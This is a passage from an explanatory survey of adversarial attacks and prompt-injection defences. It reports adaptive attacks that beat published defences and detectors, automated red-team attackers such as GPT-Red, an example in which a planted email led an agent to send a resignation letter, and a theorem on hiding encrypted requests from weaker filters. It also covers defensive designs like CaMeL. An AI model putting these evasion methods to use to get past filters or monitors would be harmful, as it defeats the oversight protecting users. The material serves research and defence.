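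The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, but the rewriting search succeeded against it 96% of the time. When MELON protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 89%.

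These are the AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a ready-made attack | Success of the search | Median tries when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
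| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Marking the text barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but it gave almost no protection. PIGuard protected the agent best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would protect even this well if their developers tuned them to raise a tolerable number of false alarms.

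Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a routine step towards what the user had asked for, so repeating the user's request didn't help and a detector had little to flag. Keeping MELON's method secret also gave limited protection. Without any knowledge of the defence, the search found texts that happened to mislead the agent only in the first run, and it succeeded 76% of the time on the model Llama 3.3. Given a description of MELON, it generated texts designed to do this and succeeded 95% of the time.

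In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares a crowd of up to 500 people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The study has other limits. The researchers gave the attacks a large budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. When attacking a detector, the search also had access to its confidence score after every try, which someone sending an email normally wouldn't have. Most defences were tested one at a time. When the researchers added a second defence to MetaSecAlign, the search still succeeded between 64% of the time (with PIGuard) and 99% (with Spotlighting). They say that stacks of several detectors failed too, but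 give no figures. The models are also out of date, and one of the newer ones, GPT-5 Mini, was harder to attack than the rest. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise those rates, but they didn't try one.

A defence that eventually fails can still make an attacker work harder. In the competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Spotlighting did not consistently lower the success rate, which was higher with it than without it on four of six models.

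### Repeated tries and stronger attackers

Other researchers have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes the most successful attack of each type against each defence and averages the success rates. On a small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

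An adaptive attacker gets more tries and can learn from each failure. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried to separate these two advantages. Their best defence combined marking and a safety reminder with a check of the model's answer. On one small model, 9.7% of jailbreaks from a fixed list got past it, but an attacker with ten tries per forbidden request succeeded on 45.0% of requests. When they hid the model's replies from the attacker in a sample of 100 requests, the attacker still succeeded on 41. Most of the increase therefore came from repeated tries alone. This matters for email assistants, because an attacker who never sees the assistant's reply can still send ten emails.

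The defence also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous from 9.6% to 19.6%. To avoid this, an earlier version protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

The newest models show the same pattern. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks that people wrote for the Gray Swan competition still work on recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that work in teams, share notes and have up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in 66 of 100 scenarios, and six other models resisted it in only 1% to 10%.

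In these scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading. A model might be less likely to take an action that looked dangerous. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards that Google puts around its models. A separate test kept those safeguards on, used harmful goals and allowed 25 tries. In that test, a version of the attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

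Results also depended on which model ran the attack. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 87% of attacks by another copy of itself. A developer who tested only with Flash would have reported a perfect score. Even an adaptive test can go out of date when a better attacking model appears.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Defences against adversarial images had already failed in this way. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images. A year later, they and Anish Athalye showed that some defences only hid the gradient. Attacks that follow the gradient fail against these defences, but the damaging alterations still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient or using a stand-in model. Researchers later developed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and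 used it to retest more than 50 defended classifiers. Many were considerably weaker than reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

Adversarial training held up better. Mądry and colleagues set it out in 2017 as a contest between two searches:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's settings, and $\delta$ is an alteration that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner search looks for the most damaging alteration to each training image, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer search adjusts the settings to reduce the loss on those altered images. The two searches alternate, so the model always trains against attacks on its current version. MetaSecAlign and similar defences instead use attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues think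 this is why they fail. Generating fresh attacks takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every training step.

Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the most robust classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. The robust classifier gets 75.3% right when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

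Some of that difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reached 91.0%. The robust models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

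Even so, the best CIFAR-10 model still gets a quarter of images wrong under attack. It is also trained only on attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount, and a sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't prove that none exists. Randomised smoothing does give a proof, for small changes. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has an ordinary classifier $f$ label each copy, and outputs the most common label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier $g$ as

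$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. Suppose the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes. If an attacker alters the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when the move is small compared with the noise, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to

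$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function used earlier for face checks, $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The label can't change while this share is above one half, which holds as long as the alteration is smaller than the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

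*Position* (2025) gives a more general version that also uses the runner-up's share of the vote. It reduces to this one if the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$. The photograph in the earlier cat-and-dog example has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0030$$

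That is about three-quarters of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. An attacker who concentrates the change can turn a single value from black to white, with little left over. The guarantee therefore protects against many invisible alterations but not against a sticker. The classifier must also classify images correctly under very heavy noise, since a $\sigma$ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white.

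Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the system estimates it by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. Even if every copy gets the same label, it takes about 690 runs to be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.99. Raising that to 0.9999 takes about 69,000 runs and increases the radius only to 1.86. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and describes even a chance below 0.1% of a false certificate as too high for critical uses. It proposes networks designed to limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

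Smoothing is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying more images than standard smoothing, almost ten times as fast. Guarantees still run out quickly as the radius grows. One earlier method in the paper's comparison certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 but only 29.2% at a radius of 3. These radii measure the sum of all the changes, so they aren't comparable with the 1.16 above.

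Adversarial training and smoothing both need a precise limit on what the attacker may change. For images, a natural choice is to allow only a small change to each pixel. But an attacker who emails an AI assistant can write anything, so there is no similar limit to use.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is hostile. The chance that a flagged document really is hostile is

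$$\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.0098$$

or about 1%. Out of a million documents, the detector catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, users lose almost 10,000 legitimate documents. If it asks a person to check each one, that person will find about 100 false alarms for every real attack and may soon stop looking carefully.

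The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. If one document in 100 were hostile, which is roughly the share of CVs with hidden text, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one in 10,000 were hostile, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.01% for half its alarms to be correct. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would mean testing about 30,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. A stricter threshold for raising alarms would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, as with face checks.

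This calculation also assumes that attackers send the same kinds of documents as those in the test set. If they can find kinds that the detector misses, the 99% figure no longer applies. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Instead of relying on a fixed list of attacks, developers can keep producing new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this is done for Atlas, a browser with an AI agent. A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes an attack and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The model revises the attack and tries again several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then uses the successful attacks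 to train the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI can see the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders, and hopes this access will help it find attacks before criminals do. It still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

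In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a stronger attacker trained alongside a group of defending models so that each side had to keep up with the other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a recreated Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. People had done better than the automated attacker in the Nasr study, but GPT-Red had far more computing power. Its training took about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

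OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the model's apparent robustness depends on the test. None of the attacks people wrote for the original competition worked on GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. But on the hardest tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted only 50% to 89% of the time. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

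GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red, so its resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence of security than its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Some of the unfamiliar attacks in Gray Swan's newer benchmark still work on it.

### More training attacks and a weaker agent

An automated attacker can also settle on a narrow class of attacks, as often happened in OpenAI's early experiments when the attacker trained against a single defender. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks.

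In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such repetition affects the defence. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 47.5% of the time and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's 27.5% of the time.

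The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of three other comparisons, which used a second model or another training method. But the evidence is thin, with only 40 tasks in each test. The biggest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the others were one or two tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The experiment does show that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them, but not that adding attacks to a given collection does harm, because the collections came from different programs.

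He and colleagues think the attacks were too alike. Both programs are rewarded for variety, but they can earn that reward by rewording the same trick. The researchers used a language model to identify the strategies in each collection and score how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both programs, the score stopped improving early in the search. The similarity of the attacks explains why thousands more might not help, but not why they would make an agent worse.

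Training on attacks also worsened performance on ordinary work. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 40% of its tasks before training. After it learned to copy correct responses to poisoned documents, it completed only 15% or 16%, depending on the collection.

The PIPETTE system gives the attacking program an extra reward when it succeeds with a new strategy. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the first model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Attackers with about 250 tries per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

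## Is the weakness unavoidable?

Attackers with enough tries have got past most of the defences described so far. Either engineers haven't yet found a method that works, or none exists. Several theorems seem to support the second possibility. They are all correct, but they depend on assumptions about the data, the model or the defender that real systems often don't meet.

### Errors close to almost every point

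In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the right answer is always clear. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers representing a point in $n$-dimensional space. Points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points of the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

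They proved that if a classifier gets even a small share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, almost every point on that sphere is close to an error. The way to keep errors as far as possible from everything else is to gather them in one round cap, like the ice around a pole. On an ordinary globe, most places are a long way from a small polar cap. In many dimensions, though, almost the whole surface lies near the equator. A random point's height above the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so a typical point is at a distance of about

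$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

from the edge of the cap. With 1% errors and $n=150{,}528$, the number of values in the cat-and-dog photograph used earlier, this is 2.33/388, or about 0.006. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the errors to one in ten million only increases the distance to 0.013.

The researchers also trained a network on spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. In similar tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

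*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to a cube, in which each value can be anything from 0 to 1, as in an image. Take a class that fills no more than half the cube. The share of its images that the classifier gets right and that have no error within a distance $\varepsilon$ is at most about

$$U\,e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$$

where $U$ measures how concentrated the images are, and equals 1 if they fill the cube evenly. In that case, at least 95% of images are wrong or have an error within a distance of 1. Spread over the whole photograph, that distance is less than one brightness step per value.

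But evenly distributed images would look like static on an old television. Suppose each value in a class of photographs stays within half of its range, which still allows far more variation than real photographs have. Then $U$ is at least $2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 182. A change that large is equivalent to shifting every value by nearly half the range from black to white, so the theorem has no bearing on invisible changes to such photographs.

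Other researchers have raised similar objections. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the argument fails if natural images lie deep inside their class, far from any boundary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a more realistic version of the argument, in which every classifier is vulnerable on pictures that a smooth function generates from random numbers. These pictures are still artificial, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry is probably not the whole explanation for adversarial examples in practice.

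Gilmer and colleagues found evidence for this themselves. For images of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows a distance about five times as large, so geometry alone can't explain why the network's errors were so close.

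### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarially trained classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images than normally trained ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives an artificial example in which no classifier can avoid this trade-off, however much data it learns from. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time and which the attacker can't reverse. It also has thousands of weak features, each only slightly more likely than not to match the correct label.

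With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 standard deviations towards the right label, their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 reverses all of those shifts, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

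$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. The designer has to choose between higher accuracy on ordinary inputs and higher accuracy under attack, because the last few percentage points of ordinary accuracy come from evidence that is easy to fake.

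To see how much of this applies to photographs, we can split errors under attack into two kinds, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) does. Ordinary errors are images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are images it gets right, but which are so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier gets 24.7% of images wrong under attack, made up of 6.4 percentage points of ordinary errors and 18.3 of boundary errors. Most of its failures are therefore on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

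The trade-off in today's classifiers probably comes more from how they learn than from the photographs they have to classify. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that even the most similar photographs from different classes in CIFAR-10 differ by more than 50 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 steps can't make two such photographs identical, even by altering both, so a rule that classifies all of these photographs correctly under attack must exist. Nobody has found a way to train a classifier that follows such a rule and also works on new photographs.

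Size may be part of the problem. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result about models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise justifies. If there are $N$ examples of $d$ numbers each and the model has $P$ adjustable settings, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}}$$

If a model's output changes steeply with its input, a small change to the input can have a large effect. A model needs only about $N$ parameters to fit $N$ training examples, but about $Nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For the 1.28 million training photographs in the usual version of ImageNet, a smooth fit takes around 190 billion parameters, while a common image classifier has about 25 million.

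This estimate assumes that photographs vary freely in all 150,528 dimensions. If they vary in only about 20, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a single class, the formula gives about 26 million settings, but the result then covers only changes that turn one realistic photograph into another. The theorem gives only the minimum number of settings a smooth model needs, so a model with more may still be jagged. It also doesn't apply to models that don't fit the noise in their labels.

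### Behaviour that a long prompt can bring out

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can make that behaviour likely. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, whose share $\alpha$ may be tiny. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which writer is at work. If every sentence is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to come from the bad writer, the bad writer's share reaches $q$ after about

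$$k=\frac1\beta\left[\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

sentences. With $\beta=1$ and a starting share of one in a million, 19 sentences bring it to 99%. If further training reduces the starting share to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 33. Making the behaviour a million times rarer has cost the attacker 14 sentences.

Real models may not meet these conditions. The two writers have to remain distinguishable throughout the prompt. Training might also teach a model to become more cautious as the evidence builds up, which a fixed mixture can't do. The developer can also limit prompt length, and the theorem doesn't apply if $\alpha$ is exactly zero.

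A developer might be able to get $\alpha$ to zero for some forbidden knowledge by keeping it out of the training data, but not for most prompt injections. The accountant's assistant must be able to email invoices to do its job, so the attacker only has to make a stranger's address seem like a suitable recipient.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, no prompt filter can work if it has much less computing power than the model.

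Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to calculate

$$r^{2^t}\bmod N,\qquad N=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, this takes $t$ squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$ and can use them to shorten the exponent. Even if $t$ is a trillion, the maker then needs only a few thousand steps.

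The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution decrypts it. A filter could reject the encrypted text as gibberish, so the attacker hides it in a prompt that reads like any other. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices as it goes, and the attacker replaces those choices with the encrypted text, which also looks random. The main model recovers the encrypted text from the prompt, solves the puzzle and obeys the request, while the filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle.

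No ordinary chatbot does this. The proof constructs a model for the purpose, so it shows that at least one model can be attacked in this way, not that every model can. It also requires the filter to have far less computing power than the model. If the model takes $t$ steps, the filter must take fewer than about $t^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would beat filters that take fewer than a million. A detector a hundredth the size of the main model might have too much computing power for the theorem to apply.

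Other versions of the proof cover much stronger filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Such a model is closer to the undetectable backdoors described earlier than to an honest model that is tricked. A filter that rewords each prompt could scramble the hidden message, but Ball and colleagues show that the message can survive if watermarks in AI-written text can survive the same kind of editing.

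They also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. This proof requires the harm itself to be hard to recognise, which they define using another puzzle. The damage from a complicated business plan might be hard to foresee, whereas it is easy to check whether an email sends invoices to an unknown address.

Part of Ball and colleagues' argument against filters outside a model applies to real systems. Some jailbreaks already hide a request in an unusual encoding, and a small filter that can't decode it will pass text that the larger model can decode. But their theorems don't cover filters with computing power close to the model's, or harm that is easy to spot, so their conclusion that no outside filter can make a model safe is too broad.

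### Whether the mathematical assumptions still hold

These proofs would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems, and AI systems made several surprising advances on related problems in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with its number of variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. None of the theorems about filters assumed the hypothesis.

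In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but ruled out NIST's new standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* that the New York Times has reported the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

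The time-lock puzzle relies on a different problem, working out $p$ and $q$ from $N$. Anyone who could do that quickly could skip the long calculation. A large quantum computer would make this possible, but nobody has announced a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. The assumption behind the main filter theorem therefore seems to hold, though the companies haven't published enough to confirm it.

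Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their main theorem can use those instead. Anthropic published an attack on certain lattice systems on 30 November, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it needs a quantum computer and far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) adds that the attack doesn't improve attacks by ordinary computers or weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser is one of the researchers behind the filter theorems and a founder of a company that sells encryption, but the independent panel that Martin cites reached the same conclusions.

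The versions with keys rest on weaker assumptions. With a shared secret key, it is enough that some function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Ciphers such as AES, which protects much of the world's data, are good evidence that such functions exist. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the best new attack Anthropic's model found on AES works on only 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. With a public key, it is enough that one secure public-key system exists, and the new standards are still only candidates for such a system.

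### What a different design could change

One limit applies to every possible system. If a forged input is identical to a genuine one, nothing that sees only the input can tell them apart. When the two overlap only partly, let $D$ be the largest difference between the chances that a genuine input and a forged one fall into the same set. For any rule,

$$\text{share of forgeries missed}+\text{share of genuine inputs rejected}\ge 1-D$$

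In the earlier face-check example, the two error rates added up to 13.4% at the best threshold, and no other rule based on the same score could get a lower total. A perfect forgery has a $D$ of 0, so a system that accepts every genuine input must also accept every forgery. An email from a colleague's stolen account can come close to a perfect forgery.

Other limits are specific to current language models. These models read instructions and data as a single sequence, and they calculate the probability of each next token with a formula that never gives exactly zero. The software around the model can rule out unlikely tokens, but not the ordinary words the model would use to carry out an injected request. A different architecture might separate instructions from data better.

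Much of the weakness of image classifiers seems to come from training. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on average, so classifiers learn the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified. This can do harm even on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues gave a simple network settings that made no errors, then continued to train it in the usual way. Its average loss improved, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. The same kind of network learned a perfect solution when trained from scratch on practically unlimited examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest number of examples.

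The task that made the weakness look inevitable has at least two solutions. Classifying photographs is much harder, because nobody can define exactly which pictures show a cat.

### Are people a counterexample?

People recognise cats very well, and nobody has made an invisible change to a photograph of one that reliably makes a person see a dog. If human vision is immune to such changes, robust vision must be possible.

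But people aren't completely immune. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several image classifiers, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. When choosing between two labels, people picked the wrong one more often if the picture had been altered. The same alterations had less effect when they were turned upside down before being added, so poorer picture quality didn't cause all of the extra errors.

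Later experiments gave people more time. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They had to pick one, and they picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. They could still see what was in the picture.

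Guy Gaziv and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the same year. Alterations designed with adversarially trained networks often changed what people reported seeing, while alterations of the same overall size designed with ordinary networks hardly affected their answers. The alterations were larger than those that fool ordinary classifiers, but smaller than researchers had thought necessary to mislead a person.

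Researchers have to design attacks on human vision using a stand-in model, because they can't calculate a gradient through someone's brain or test a million versions of a picture on one person. Human vision may therefore have weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for. On current evidence, it is far more robust than ordinary classifiers but not perfect, which suggests that machines could become much harder to fool, though not impossible.

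Scams are a closer comparison for language models. People can tell an instruction from a piece of information, yet employees still pay false invoices and believe callers who claim to be from the bank. A better architecture alone is therefore unlikely to end this kind of deception. However, people sometimes learn a general lesson where a trained network learns only particular cases, as with the ring trick in Go.

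The comparison with scams fails when many copies of one model are in use. Suppose a fraudulent email has a 0.2% chance of fooling each of 10,000 employees, independently of the others. It will fool about 20 of them. If 10,000 identical assistants always reacted the same way, a new email with the same 0.2% chance would fool either all of them or none. The average over many such emails would still be 20, but the attacker could test emails on a private copy and send only one that fools it. Real assistants fall between these two cases, because their responses vary and their mailboxes differ.

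A scammer can't rehearse on a copy of a human victim, and a failed attempt may lead the victim to warn others. But AI developers can repair every copy of a system at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers didn't have to do anything, whereas a company has to teach each new employee about invoice fraud.

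## What protects a system whose model can still be fooled?

The defences described so far are meant to stop an attacker from fooling the model. Since some attacks will still get through, engineers can also limit what a fooled model can do. If the accountant's assistant has no way to email outsiders, a stranger can't get it to email him her invoices, however convincing his message is.

David C of the NCSC recommends that developers assume an attacker can use every tool they connect to the model, and restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

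He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The assistant may send invoices as long as it has read only the accountant's request. Once it opens a stranger's email, it may do only what her company would let the stranger do, which is almost nothing.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that a strict version of this rule prevents leaks. The first step was to define a leak. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, so a ban on revealing anything private would be too strict. Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. Let $O(m,s)$ be what the attacker sees after sending email $m$ when the private data is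 $s$, and let $R(m,s)$ be the same for the twin. The assistant is secure if, for any two possible values $s$ and $s'$,

$$\exists m:\ O(m,s)\neq O(m,s')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists m':\ R(m',s)\neq R(m',s')$$

Dongol proves that an attacker can learn nothing from the assistant that they couldn't also learn by emailing the twin, provided that software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use when the model first reads outside text. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and that the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys.

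The protection depends on when the assistant gives up its sending tool. If it does so after reading the email but before opening a secret file, the file is safe, but anything private already in its memory could have leaked after it read the email and before it gave up the tool. The rule also severely limits the assistant, which can't reply to an email it has read. The theorem doesn't cover usefulness, so software that refused every tool call would also satisfy it.

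### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent keep using its tools after outside text arrives. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits the work between a privileged model that plans and can use tools and a quarantined model that has no tools. Only the quarantined model reads outside text.

Suppose the accountant asks for the delivery date in Acme's latest email to go to her colleague Julia. The planning model receives only this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program:

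```
message = find_latest_email(sender="Acme")
date = quarantined_model("What is the delivery date?", message)
send_email(to="Julia", body=date)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as `message`, without showing it to the planning model. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer. If the email contains an instruction to send invoices elsewhere, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return text.

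The software also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. For example, a rule might forbid emailing anything derived from private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

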